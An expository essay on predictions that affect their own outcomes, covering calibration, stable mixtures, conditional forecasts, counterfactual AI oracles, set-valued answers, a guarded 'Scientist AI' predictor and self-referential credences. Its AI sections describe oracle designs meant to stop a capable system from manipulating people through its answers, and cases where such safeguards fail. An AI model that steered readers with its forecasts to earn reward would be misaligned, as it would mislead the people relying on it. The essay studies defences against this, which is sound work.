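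The method fails if the adversary hears the draw before he chooses the weather. He can then send rain after every 40% and sunshine after every 41%, so both tallies keep getting worse. A contrarian who hears the prediction can do the same. Scriven's contrarian can't, because he has to work out an unspoken prediction from the predictor's program, and the program doesn't determine the draw. Unlike the weather, health authorities respond to forecasts, so the method gives no protection in the threshold example.

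### A statement about its own price

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a way to handle a similar problem without random answers. A *logical inductor* is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. Each probability is like the market price of a share that pays £1 if the statement is true. The program sets these prices so that no trader who uses an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

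Suppose each day has its own statement, which says that the statement's price that day is below 50p. If the price is 30p, the statement is true and a share in it is worth £1, so traders should buy. If the price is 70p, the statement is false and the share is worthless, so they should sell. A logical inductor that kept setting prices well away from 50p would lose money without limit, so over time the prices approach 50p.

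Each of these statements is still either true or false, and anyone who could see the exact price would know which. The traders can't profit from the fraction of a penny that decides it, because their orders have to vary continuously with the price. A trader who buys at 49.999p must buy almost as much at 50.001p. The logical inductor therefore gives a sensible answer to a question that a predictor limited to "true" or "false" could not answer correctly, though a judge who could react to tiny differences would still find fault with it.

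### When the audience hears the number drawn

In Perdomo's setting, the forecaster draws a number p at random, the audience reacts to that number, and the event then happens with probability R(p). The reaction can change abruptly with p. A minimal requirement is that her average forecast match the share of cases in which the event happens, and Perdomo finds this standard in the proofs of 1954. In the threshold example, a forecaster can meet it by tossing a coin to choose between announcing 0% and 100%. Her forecasts average 50% and the epidemic comes half the time, but it comes exactly when she has said 0%, so every forecast is as wrong as it could be.

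Perdomo therefore uses stricter tests. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A test gives a weight c(p) to each forecast p, and the forecaster passes if the average of

c(p) × (y − p)

is close to zero. If c(p) is always 1, the test only compares averages. If c(p) = p, the test gives more weight to high forecasts. The forecaster who tosses a coin between 0% and 100% then scores −1/2 and fails, because her forecasts of 0% have no weight and each forecast of 100% is too high by 1.

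With enough trials, a forecaster can learn to pass any finite list of tests, to whatever accuracy she wants, without knowing R in advance. This holds even if R jumps, as long as the weights in each test vary continuously with the forecast. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials.

In the threshold example, the forecaster can solve the problem by announcing either 50% or 50.1%, with equal probability. If she says 50%, the authorities do nothing and the epidemic comes, so her forecast is too low by about 1/2. If she says 50.1%, they act and it doesn't come, so her forecast is too high by about 1/2. A continuous test gives the two figures almost the same weight, so the errors cancel.

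A test that treats the two figures separately shows that she is not strictly calibrated, because an epidemic followed every forecast of 50% and none of the forecasts of 50.1%. No other lottery would make her strictly calibrated either. When the audience reacts to the number it hears, strict calibration requires R(p) = p for every number she uses, and no number in this example satisfies that.

Perdomo claims that one can always predict social events accurately, however they react to predictions. That is true only if "accurately" allows for this blurring. If an auditor rounded the forecasts to whole percentages, they would look calibrated, because an epidemic followed about half of the forecasts of 50%. A tenth of a percentage point may matter to few people, but in this example it decides whether the authorities act.

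Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass all these tests and still be among the least accurate available. Suppose the event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. No single forecast is self-consistent, but choosing with equal probability between 50% and a figure just above it passes every continuous test. The average squared error is then about 0.25, the highest that any forecast in this example can have. A forecaster who always announces 0% makes the event's probability 1%, so her average squared error is 0.01. In both cases the announcements miss the true probability by about one point, but always announcing 0% gives a lower error because it makes the outcome almost certain and therefore easy to predict.

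### Stable mixtures

Suppose the forecaster in the threshold example retrains after each outcome, announcing whatever forecast would have had the least squared error last time. Her forecasts then alternate between 0 and 1 forever, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* describes.

She could instead draw her forecast from a lottery, or *mixture*. The same paper calls a mixture stable if no fixed forecast would have had a lower average error on the outcomes that the mixture itself brought about. Here are three candidates:

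| What she announces | Epidemics that follow | Her average squared error | Lowest error of any fixed forecast on the same outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, with equal probability | Half the time | 1 | 0.25 (always 0.5) |
| 0.5 or 0.51, with equal probability | Half the time | 0.255 | 0.25 (always 0.5) |
| Always 0.5 | Every time | 0.25 | 0 (always 1) |

The mixture of 0 and 1 is far from stable, because a constant forecast of 0.5 would have cut the error from 1 to 0.25. The mixture of 0.5 and 0.51 is nearly stable, because the best fixed forecast would have cut the error by only 0.005. Replacing 0.51 with 0.501 lowers that reduction to about 0.0005.

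No mixture in this example is exactly stable. Every announcement is wrong by at least 1/2, so the average squared error is at least 0.25. It equals 0.25 only if she always announces 0.5, but then the epidemic always comes, so a constant forecast of 1 would have been perfect. With any other mixture, her error is above 0.25, and a constant forecast of 0.5 would have done better. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give another example in which mixtures can get arbitrarily close to stability without reaching it.

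A small change to retraining is enough to find a nearly stable mixture. Instead of fitting her forecast to the last outcome, the forecaster fits it to all outcomes so far, which under squared error means announcing their average. If she starts at 0, her forecasts run

0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, …

Every second forecast from the third onwards is 1/2, and the ones in between fall towards 1/2. The hundredth is 50/99, or about 50.5%. If she then draws one of her past forecasts at random, she has a nearly stable mixture, which becomes more stable as she collects more outcomes.

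The general theorem in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* covers any *no-regret* method, meaning one whose average disadvantage per round against the best fixed forecast in hindsight shrinks to zero as the rounds go on. After many rounds, a random draw from the method's past forecasts is nearly stable, however the audience reacts. The proof relies on no-regret methods keeping their guarantee even against an opponent who, like an audience, sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Foster and Vohra's guarantee does not hold against such an opponent.

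Farina and Perdomo explain why nearly stable mixtures exist by imagining a contest between a forecaster, who picks a mixture, and a critic, who picks a fixed forecast. The critic's score is how much better his forecast would have done than hers on the outcomes that her mixture produced. If he chooses first, she can copy him, and he scores zero. By the minimax theorem from game theory, the order of play makes no difference under certain conditions. So even if she goes first, she has mixtures that keep his score as close to zero as she likes.

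The theorem requires the loss to be *convex* in the forecast, as squared error is. A loss is convex if its value at any point between two forecasts never lies above the straight line joining their losses. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4, so randomising can fail when the loss isn't convex.

They also reduce the number of models that must be tried. This matters because a social media company may collect plenty of data every day but be able to launch a new model only a few dozen times a year. With the no-regret approach, the number of models the company has to try grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted distance from stability. Their new method repeatedly shrinks the region left to search, and the number grows roughly as d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters. Halving ε then requires only about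 d more trials, up to a modest factor, whereas finding a single stable model can be intractable.

When the audience reacts mildly and the loss is well behaved, the company can also do without the lottery, because the average of the models in a suitable mixture is nearly stable. The average is not nearly stable in the threshold example, where the average of 0.5 and 0.51 is 0.505. A forecaster who always announced 0.505 would trigger the measures and be wrong every time.

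### When a random answer can replace silence

Each of these results guarantees something about a probability, a long record or a comparison with other forecasts, but not that a particular announcement will be true. When the forecaster in the threshold example draws 50%, the epidemic is certain once she publishes it. A forecaster who must never be wrong therefore can't use the lottery instead of abstaining.

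A predictor can give a random answer instead of abstaining if the outcome is fixed before she draws it. In the coin-matching game, a player who shows heads at random half the time can truthfully say that her opponent has an even chance of winning, and no opponent can exploit her even if he knows her method.

A lottery also works if many people each receive a separate draw and the outcome depends on all of them together. Suppose 10,000 drivers can choose between two equally good roads. If a navigation service tells all of them that the first road will be faster, they will jam it and make the prediction false. If it assigns each driver to a road by a separate coin toss, and they comply, each road will almost certainly get between 4,800 and 5,200 cars. The service can then correctly predict that the two roads will take about the same time.

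The third case is a user who only adds up many forecasts. Suppose the authorities in 200 districts all behave as in the threshold example, and a forecaster randomly draws 50% or 50.1% separately for each district. A health ministry budgeting for the whole country will expect about 100 epidemics, and about 100 will occur. The forecasts are good enough for the national budget, even though each one is off by about 50 percentage points. They would be useless for deciding which hospitals to supply.

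For a single district, "no forecast" is more honest than a forecast of 50%, which suggests that the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss. An ignorant forecaster might well announce the same number, but this forecaster knows what will happen once she has spoken. Her lottery also depends on the authorities not knowing how it works. If they did, they could read 50% as a warning of an epidemic and take measures, just as depositors who knew the bank analyst's rule could interpret the analyst's silence.

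A lottery also changes how often the epidemic happens. If the authorities do nothing without a forecast, silence leads to an epidemic every time, and the lottery halves the risk. If they instead take measures by default, silence prevents every epidemic, and the lottery lets half of them happen.

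## Sets, conditional forecasts and approximate answers instead of silence

A lottery still gives the authorities one number at a time. A forecaster who has no self-consistent number can instead change the kind of answer she gives. Four ways of doing this lead to very different results in the threshold example:

| What she publishes | In the threshold example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A separate forecast for each response | "100% without measures, 0% with them" | The authorities choose measures, and no epidemic comes |
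| A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it | "100%" | The authorities take measures, and no epidemic comes |
| A set of probabilities | "0% or 100%" | It depends on how the authorities read the set |
| The number that is least wrong | "50%" | The authorities do nothing, and the epidemic comes |

### One forecast for each response

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome separately for each way the audience might respond. Boeken and colleagues mention the temperature forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which vary with how much pollution the world goes on to produce.

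In the threshold example, the forecaster publishes two probabilities of an epidemic, 100% if the authorities take no measures and 0% if they do. In Boeken and colleagues' version, the authorities compare the figures and choose the option with the lower risk, so they take measures and no epidemic comes. Both figures are correct, although any single figure would have been wrong. They would stay correct even if the authorities changed their minds and cancelled the measures, because the epidemic would then come, as forecast for that case.

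Boeken and colleagues prove a general theorem about when a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist. Suppose we know which things can influence which, but not how. If the condition blocks every route that connects the forecast with the outcome, the outcome under each condition doesn't depend on the forecast, so for any audience reaction there is exactly one correct conditional forecast. If any route stays open, at least one possible reaction leaves no conditional forecast correct, though other reactions may still allow one.

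In the epidemic, this means the forecast must affect the outcome only through the measures. Suppose citizens also read it, and stay at home if the figure for "no measures" is above 50%, which prevents the epidemic just as reliably. If the authorities then fail to act, any figure above 50% is wrong because people stay at home, and any other figure is wrong because they go out. The original problem therefore recurs in the forecast for "no measures". The forecaster can solve it with more detailed conditions, giving 100% if neither the authorities nor the citizens act and 0% if either does. But if the outcome depends on ten separate yes-or-no responses, she may need 1,024 figures.

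A conditional forecast can also make itself wrong when something influences both the response and the outcome. In an invented example, half of all outbreaks are severe, and the authorities can tell which from hospital reports, but the forecaster can't. Measures cut the risk of an epidemic to 40% in a severe outbreak and to 0% in a mild one. If the published risk "with measures" is above 30%, the authorities impose measures on every outbreak, and otherwise only on severe ones. If she publishes 40%, mild outbreaks get measures too, and the average risk among outbreaks with measures is 20%. If she publishes 20%, only severe outbreaks get measures, and the risk among them is 40%. No single figure is correct, even though the forecast doesn't affect how well the measures work. She needs separate figures for severe and mild outbreaks.

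Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe a medical case, based on a study from Pittsburgh, in which a forecast that ignored how doctors would respond to it could have led to deaths. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave lower risks to patients with asthma. These patients had done better because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to admit only high-risk patients, they would have sent the asthmatics home, and the forecasts of low risk would have been wrong. Separate forecasts for treatment at home and in hospital avoid this mistake, but they are harder to make because past records contain few asthmatics whom doctors sent home.

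Only one of the conditions comes about, so nobody can check the other forecasts directly. Suppose no epidemic had threatened, and the forecaster had still published a 100% chance of an epidemic without measures and 0% with them. The authorities would have taken measures, no epidemic would have come, and her error would have gone unnoticed. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct but not counterfactually correct. The missing outcome also makes it hard to design a scoring rule that rewards her for getting both figures right.

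Conditional forecasts don't help when the outcome is the audience's response to the forecast. A prediction affects the contrarian's vote only through his decision how to vote, so a condition that blocked this influence would have to fix the decision, leaving an empty forecast such as "If he decides to vote 1, he will vote 1." A predictor could truthfully announce that he will do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts, but that describes how he responds to predictions and leaves open how he will vote.

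A forecaster can sometimes avoid the audience's reaction by forecasting only a short time ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who did this, assuming that new public health measures would have little effect within that time.

### A forecast for a world in which nobody reads it

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI system that answers each question as if nobody would ever see the answer. This design removes the incentive for a highly capable system to earn rewards by using its answers to manipulate people. Usually, the system shuts down without a reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, there is an *erasure*, in which nobody ever reads the answer and an automatic process waits for the outcome, then rewards the system for its accuracy.

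If F is the quantity in question and o is the answer, the reward is

I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², whose expected value is highest when o is the expected value of F. Only erasures count, so the best answer is

o = E(F | erasure),

the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't affect the outcome, so there is no fixed-point equation to solve. The best answer exists however the audience would have reacted to it. But the question must be one that people can settle after an erasure. Asking whether a treatment will work, for example, is useful only if someone tries the treatment even when the answer has disappeared.

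In the threshold example, the oracle announces the silent baseline of 100%, which would have been correct if the oracle had not announced it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that we want such self-defeating predictions when we ask an oracle about risks. It also proposes a version in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real answers.

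Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, the companies earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people read it, a company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the answer that earns the most reward is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been self-consistent, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. A counterfactual oracle can therefore give a wrong forecast even when a correct one exists.

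Heitzig objected that a silent baseline, which forecasts what would happen if the predictor said nothing, describes the wrong world once someone reads it. A hospital manager who needs to know how many beds will be full next month should not plan for an epidemic that the warning will prevent. The objection does not apply when publishing the baseline leaves it correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a similar case, a *top answer preserving* question, whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle says anything.

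The best reply to Heitzig is that every decision involves comparing possible futures, at most one of which will happen. Authorities deciding whether to act need to know what will happen if they don't, and that forecast is useful even if they then prevent the outcome. Zezulka and Genin defend counterfactual predictions on similar grounds, with an example based on a recent case in Austria. An employment service with a limited number of training places predicts who will be out of work for a long time. Some policymakers want to reserve the places for people at moderate risk because they think those at high risk won't benefit, while others want to help those at highest risk first. If the service denies training to high-risk people, they are more likely to stay unemployed, which will make the forecasts look accurate.

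Both sides can test their assumptions by predicting how each person would do with and without training. In earlier work with Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that training tended to help high-risk workers more. Giving these workers priority would reduce the gender gap in re-employment without increasing long-term unemployment, so the two sides had less to disagree about than they thought.

This reply works better for conditional forecasts than for the counterfactual oracle. The oracle would announce a risk of 100% even if the measures were useless. That forecast is enough for authorities who already know that the measures work, but others also need to know the risk if the measures are taken.

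Random erasures have an advantage over ordinary silence. The bank analyst's silence caused runs because she was silent only about fragile banks. If a lottery erases forecasts regardless of their content, depositors learn nothing from a missing forecast and have no new reason to withdraw their savings. The oracle would then announce a 30% risk for a fragile bank, the central bank would lend, and the risk would fall to 5%.

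But the method can fail badly if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, which Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against. In the threshold example, the second oracle would answer 100%, and the authorities would usually read this and prevent the epidemic. Erasing the first oracle's answer would therefore usually lead to no epidemic, so the first oracle's best answer is close to 0%. This answer is usually not erased, so the authorities read it, do nothing, and the epidemic comes. To prevent this, the two answers have to be erased together.

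### A set of probabilities

Heitzig instead proposes that the oracle predict what will happen once people have read its answer, and reply with a set of probabilities. The method is mainly meant for questions with several self-consistent answers, because an AI system that could choose among them might use that choice to steer events. It also produces an answer when no single probability is self-consistent.

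Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set C. We could call C self-consistent if f(C) is in C, but then "anything from 0% to 100%" would always qualify. Readers may also act on only part of the set. Someone who hears "10% or 90%" may settle on 90% and behave as if that had been the whole answer. Heitzig therefore calls C *strongly self-consistent* if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

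This means that C contains exactly the probabilities that can result when readers adopt some part of C and act on it. These parts include C itself and the empty set ∅. Announcing ∅ amounts to refusing to answer, so f(∅) is the silent baseline. Every strongly self-consistent set contains f(∅).

Heitzig proposes that the oracle announce the smallest strongly self-consistent set, which exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. Let F(C) be the set on the right-hand side of the equation. Enlarging C can only enlarge F(C), because the larger set keeps all its old parts. Consider every set C for which F(C) ⊆ C, such as the whole interval from 0 to 1, and let M be the set of numbers they all share. For each such C, M ⊆ C, so F(M) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since F(M) lies inside all of these sets, F(M) ⊆ M. Applying F again gives F(F(M)) ⊆ F(M), so F(M) is one of the sets C, and therefore M ⊆ F(M). Hence F(M) = M.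 Every strongly self-consistent set is also one of the sets C, so M is the smallest.

Similar reasoning showed earlier that a reaction function that never falls has a fixed point. This version needs no assumptions about how the audience reacts, because F(C) can't shrink as C grows, even if people's reactions jump or go against the forecast.

The oracle can find the smallest set by starting from ∅ and applying F repeatedly until nothing new appears. In some cases the results approach a number without reaching it, so Heitzig then restricts the answers to sets that contain their limits.

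Heitzig doesn't apply the method to the threshold example, but the calculation is short:

1. If the oracle refuses to answer, the epidemic is certain, so the set starts as {1}.
2. Readers who adopt 1 take measures, and the probability becomes 0. The set is now {0, 1}.
3. Readers who adopt 0 do nothing, and the probability becomes 1, which is already in the set.
4. Readers may also act on the whole set {0, 1}. The authorities' rule doesn't cover such an answer, but if they either take measures or do nothing, the probability is again 0 or 1, and the set is complete.

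If the authorities instead toss a coin whenever an answer includes figures on both sides of the threshold, 1/2 is added to the set, which then stops growing. Heitzig also considers allowing only intervals, which are easier to report. The smallest interval containing both 0 and 1 is the whole range [0, 1].

A forecaster who may give answers of this kind can be both sound and total, but her answers give a contrarian audience almost no information. The authorities learn from {0, 1} that the epidemic is either certain to happen or certain not to, but not which reaction prevents it. The answer [0, 1] rules out no probability. At most, a reader who knows the method can infer that no narrower interval would have been self-consistent, much as the authorities could draw conclusions from being told that no forecast would hold.

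Sets are more informative when the audience reacts mildly. In the crop market where the harvest price is 150 minus half the price that growers expect, the silent baseline (the price with no forecast) is 110. If growers who hear a range expect some price within it, the smallest self-consistent interval that includes this baseline is 95 to 110, because expecting 110 leads to a price of 95, and expecting any price between 95 and 110 leads to one between 95 and 102.5. In the market where the price is 300 minus twice the expected price, and growers who hear no forecast expect last year's 80, each resulting price is further from 100 than the one before. The interval therefore grows until it covers every price from 0 to 300, assuming that prices can't be negative. Yet 100 is self-consistent in both markets, so a forecaster who can find that number doesn't need the interval.

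Taking away the oracle's choice doesn't make its answer harmless either. In the bank example where forecasts of 5% and 95% were both self-consistent, the smallest set is {5%} if 5% of depositors would withdraw their savings without any forecast. But if rumours would cause 95% to withdraw without a forecast, the smallest set is {95%}. Announcing {95%} lets the run go ahead, although a forecast of 5% would have prevented it and also been correct. Heitzig describes a wider version that includes every self-consistent number, and leaves open which version is better.

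### The least wrong number

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called *Scientist AI* that can explicitly abstain. Its *Predictor* always estimates a probability from a fixed set of data, but separate code, the *Scaffold*, controls what is released and can replace the estimate with "noprediction".

The designers train the Predictor to answer questions about the effects of released forecasts, such as how likely an epidemic would be if the system released a forecast of 50%. It can therefore estimate R(p) for each p. The training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, so it gains nothing by making its forecasts come true. Before releasing a forecast q for an event y, given information x, the Scaffold looks for a value such that

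q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. This is the equation p = R(p) again, with an estimated reaction function. If several values satisfy it, the Scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none does, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Scaffold can release a value that approximately minimises the *residual*, the difference between the two sides of the equation.

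In the threshold example, the residual is smallest at a forecast of exactly 50%, where it is 0.5. The Scaffold would therefore release 50%, the authorities would do nothing, and the epidemic would come. A forecast of 51% would prevent the epidemic, but choosing by the residual alone rules it out because its residual is 0.51.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor is honest, but releasing this number would not be honest. If the Scaffold queries an accurate Predictor for the probability of an epidemic after a release of 50%, the result will be that an epidemic is almost certain. The system would be publishing a forecast that it had already calculated to be wrong.

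The Scaffold abstains on the basis of a different test, the *guardrail*. The designers specify a harmful event and a limit α. Let h be the predicted probability of that event if the system releases the forecast, and h₀ the probability if it abstains. The guardrail withholds the forecast if

ln(h / (1 − h)) − ln(h₀ / (1 − h₀)) ≥ α.

The left-hand side measures how much the release increases the odds of harm. The designers keep all probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1 so that this measure stays finite, and they count any decrease as zero.

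Suppose the harmful event is the epidemic. It occurs whether the system releases a forecast of 50% or abstains, so the difference is 0 and the forecast passes for any positive α. Now suppose the authorities take measures by default and drop them only if they hear a forecast of 50% or less. Abstaining then prevents the epidemic, and releasing 50% causes it. If the designers keep probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, the difference is about 13.8, so releasing the forecast multiplies the odds of an epidemic by about a million. The guardrail would withhold the forecast for any reasonable α.

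The forecast of 50% is equally wrong in both cases, but the guardrail blocks it only when abstaining is safer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes abstaining is the cautious option, and that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis.

When no forecast is self-consistent, whether the system should abstain depends largely on the smallest residual. In the election with 999 voters, the best forecast is wrong by a single vote, and withholding it would help nobody. In the threshold example, the best forecast is wrong by 50 percentage points, so "no prediction" is better than a figure that falsely suggests the outcome is a coin toss.

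Bengio and colleagues already list the residual among the acceptable criteria for deciding what to release, so the designers could have the Scaffold abstain whenever the smallest residual exceeds, say, two percentage points. This would catch the unstable forecasts that the guardrail lets through.

In the threshold example, the system could also do better than abstain when no single figure is self-consistent. The Predictor can estimate the risk both with and without measures, so the Scaffold could release both estimates. It would then need "noprediction" only for questions such as the contrarian's vote, where a conditional forecast would be uninformative.

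## Beliefs about one's own beliefs and choices

A forecaster who can't announce a self-consistent prediction can still make a correct one if she keeps it secret from the people it would influence. But a person can't keep a belief about her own beliefs secret from herself, so it can affect the beliefs it is about even if she tells no one.

Philosophers call the probability a person assigns to a claim her *credence* in it. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, discusses two cases from Hilary Greaves (2013) in which a person's credence in an outcome affects its chance. James is stuck in the Alps and has to jump across a chasm. Confidence improves his run-up, and if his credence that he will make it is x, his chance of making it is also x. Alice is up for promotion, but her boss dislikes confident people and she can't hide her confidence. If her credence that she will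 get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x.

The reaction function now gives the chance of the outcome for each credence the person might have. For Alice, R(x) = 1 − x, so only a credence of 1/2 is self-consistent. For James, R(x) = x, so every credence matches his chance of success. However, only 0 and 1 are sure to match what happens, and only 1 is sure to get him across. If Alice's boss instead promotes her if and only if her credence is below 1/2, she has no self-consistent credence.

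### A sentence about one's own credence

Michael Caie (2013) put this problem into a single sentence. In Bowen's version, a woman called Alex stipulates the meaning of a sentence α:

*(α) Alex's credence in α is less than 1/2.*

Suppose that Alex understands the sentence and always knows her own credences. If her credence in α is 0.2, then α is true. She can see this, so she should raise her credence to 1. But a credence of 1 is not less than 1/2, so α is now false and she should lower her credence to 0, which makes α true again. A credence of exactly 1/2 doesn't help, because it makes α false. (A logical inductor settles near 1/2 on a similar sentence, but only because its traders can't react to tiny differences.) So

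R(x) = 1 if x < 1/2, and R(x) = 0 if x ≥ 1/2.

Apart from the value at exactly 1/2, this is the reaction function of the threshold example.

Caie used a similar sentence to prove that two attractive principles of rationality conflict. *Probabilism* requires credences to obey the laws of probability, so a person's credences in a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Credences that obey these laws are *coherent*. *Rational introspection* requires a person to be confident about what her credences are. Caie's sentence concerns a man called Hiro:

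*(#) It is not the case that Hiro's credence in # is at least 1/2.*

The proof considers two cases:

1. Suppose Hiro's credence in # is at least 1/2. By introspection, he has a credence above 1/2 that this is so. But "Hiro's credence in # is at least 1/2" is the negation of #. His credences in # and its negation therefore add up to more than 1, which violates probabilism.
2. Suppose his credence in # is not at least 1/2. By introspection, he has a credence above 1/2 that it is not. But that is exactly what # states, so his credence in # is above 1/2 after all, which is a contradiction.

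The second case is impossible even without probabilism. So if Hiro has a credence in # and knows what it is, he must be in the first case, with incoherent credences. Caie concluded that rationality sometimes permits such incoherence.

Someone with poor self-knowledge can avoid the conflict. If Alex thinks there is a 40% chance that her credence in α is below 1/2, then a credence of 0.4 in α fits her evidence. She is like the forecaster who had a self-consistent forecast only because she didn't know the authorities' threshold. The problem remains even if real people misjudge their own credences because, as Bowen notes, the argument requires only that an ideally rational person with good introspection be possible.

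### Incoherent credences and the aim of accuracy

Incoherent credences normally have two arguments against them. One is that they are needlessly inaccurate. Suppose each credence costs Alex the square of its distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Here are some credences she might have in α and its negation:

| Credence in α | Credence in not-α | α is then | Total penalty |
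|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | True | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | True | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | False | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | False | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | False | 0.25 |

Only the last pair is incoherent, and it has the lowest penalty. The penalty for coherent credences of x and 1 − x is 2(1 − x)² if x is below 1/2 and 2x² otherwise, so it is never less than 0.5.

The usual argument for coherence is that for every incoherent pair of credences, some coherent pair is more accurate whether the statement is true or false. For the pair 0.5 and 1, one such coherent pair is 0.25 and 0.75. Its penalty is 0.125 instead of 0.25 if α is false, and 1.125 instead of 1.25 if α is true. But if Alex switched to it, she would make α true, and her penalty would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. The argument assumes that her credences don't affect whether the statement is true, but they do affect whether α is true.

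The other argument is that a bookmaker can exploit incoherent credences. With credences of 0.5 in α and 1 in its negation, Alex would pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if α is true and £1 for a ticket worth £1 if α is false. She would spend £1.50 and get back £1, losing 50p. But here a bookmaker who knows her credences can win at least 50p from her even if they are coherent. For example, if her credence in α is 0.2, then α is true, and he can sell her a worthless ticket on its negation for 80p.

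So if Alex should adopt whichever credences will be most accurate, she should be incoherent. Greaves gave a case that casts doubt on choosing credences this way. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, and ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. Each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out if she is certain that there is a child in front of her, and all of them will come out if she is certain that there isn't.

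If Emily believes that the child in front of her exists, the best credence she can have about each of the other ten is 1/2, for a total penalty of 2.5. If she convinces herself that the child doesn't exist, she incurs a penalty of 1 for that false belief, but she can be certain and correct about the other ten. She would be more accurate overall, but denying what she plainly sees hardly seems rational. Greaves tested several decision theories on such cases and found that none matched intuition in all of them.

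In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie doesn't think such "epistemic bribes" clearly refute the aim of accuracy, since a simple principle that works well elsewhere may have surprising results. But he also objects that to choose the credence with the highest expected accuracy, a person needs credences about how accuracy depends on her choice. She may lack the concepts to consider all the possibilities, and the expected accuracy may then be undefined. If it is, the principle permits every credence, forbids every credence or gives no verdict, even when some credences are clearly more reasonable than others.

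Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein, whose account Caie mentions as an alternative, value accuracy but hold that beliefs should fit the world and that we shouldn't choose them for their power to make the world fit them. James Joyce, who developed the accuracy argument for coherence in 1998, has defended a similar view. This approach lets Emily trust her eyes and refuse the bribe, and it removes the accuracy argument for incoherence. But it doesn't settle what credence Alex should have in α, because any credence she adopts makes some other credence fit the facts better.

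### Indeterminate credences

Perhaps Alex should have a range of probabilities rather than a single one. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) adapts Kripke's theory of truth to sentences about their own probabilities, and gives some of these sentences only a range of values. In a 2018 talk, *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios*, Campbell-Moore suggests adopting imprecise probabilities whenever every opinion a person could form would make them want to change it.

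An *imprecise credence* is a set of numbers. On one interpretation, each number in the set is an acceptable way of making the person's belief precise, and it is indeterminate which of them is her credence. Suppose Alex's set for α is {0, 1}. If her credence is 0, α is true and her credence should be 1. If it is 1, α is false and her credence should be 0. Reflection swaps the two numbers but leaves the set unchanged, so the set is stable even though neither number is. Heitzig's method gave the same set in the threshold example, and the set is equally uninformative in both cases.

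This solution requires Alex's credence to be truly indeterminate. If she can tell that she has the set {0, 1} instead of a single number, she may reason that she has no credence below 1/2. Then α is false, and she seems to have a reason to adopt a credence of 0.

### Suspending judgement

Alex could also *suspend judgement*, which means neither believing nor disbelieving α. This differs from having a credence of 1/2 in α. That credence makes α false, and someone who knows she has it can see that α is false.

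Suppose first that suspending judgement means having no credence in α at all. Then Caie's proof no longer applies, because its second introspection principle assumes that the person has credences in the relevant statements. But α still seems to be either true or false, and which it is depends on the wording:

- α states that Alex's credence is less than 1/2. If she has no credence, then nothing is less than 1/2, and α is false.
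- Hiro's sentence # denies that his credence is at least 1/2. If he has no credence, this denial is correct, and # is true.

The two sentences work the same way for someone who has a credence but differ for someone who has none, as "false" and "not true" differ in the strengthened liar.

In either case, the thinker can notice the answer, but believing it makes it wrong. If Alex realises that she has no credence in α and concludes that α is false, she then has a credence close to 0, which makes α true. If Hiro concludes that # is true, he has a high credence in it, which makes # false. To keep suspending judgement, each must avoid drawing a simple conclusion from something they know about themselves.

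That is a drawback, but it isn't a contradiction. While Alex suspends judgement, she has no false belief about α, and a friend can truthfully say that α is false. The forecaster asked whether she would fail to answer "yes" was in a similar position, but she could know the answer and keep quiet, while Alex has to avoid forming the belief.

Bowen gives a more developed account, in which suspending judgement is a definite attitude, not just the absence of one. Bowen represents it with an imprecise credence. Unlike Campbell-Moore's set, as interpreted above, this credence represents a fully determinate attitude. Alex definitely has no view on certain comparisons, such as whether α is more or less likely than heads on a fair coin.

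One can then write a sentence about the set itself, such as "Not every number in Alex's set for this sentence is at least 1/2." If every number in her set is at least 1/2, the sentence is false. If her set runs from 0 to 1, the sentence is true, and she can work this out. Bowen calls this a *revenge problem* and replies that Alex's attitude to such a sentence should be indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about which set she has. But a further sentence about indeterminate attitudes then requires another level of indeterminacy, and so on without end, as with the halting testers.

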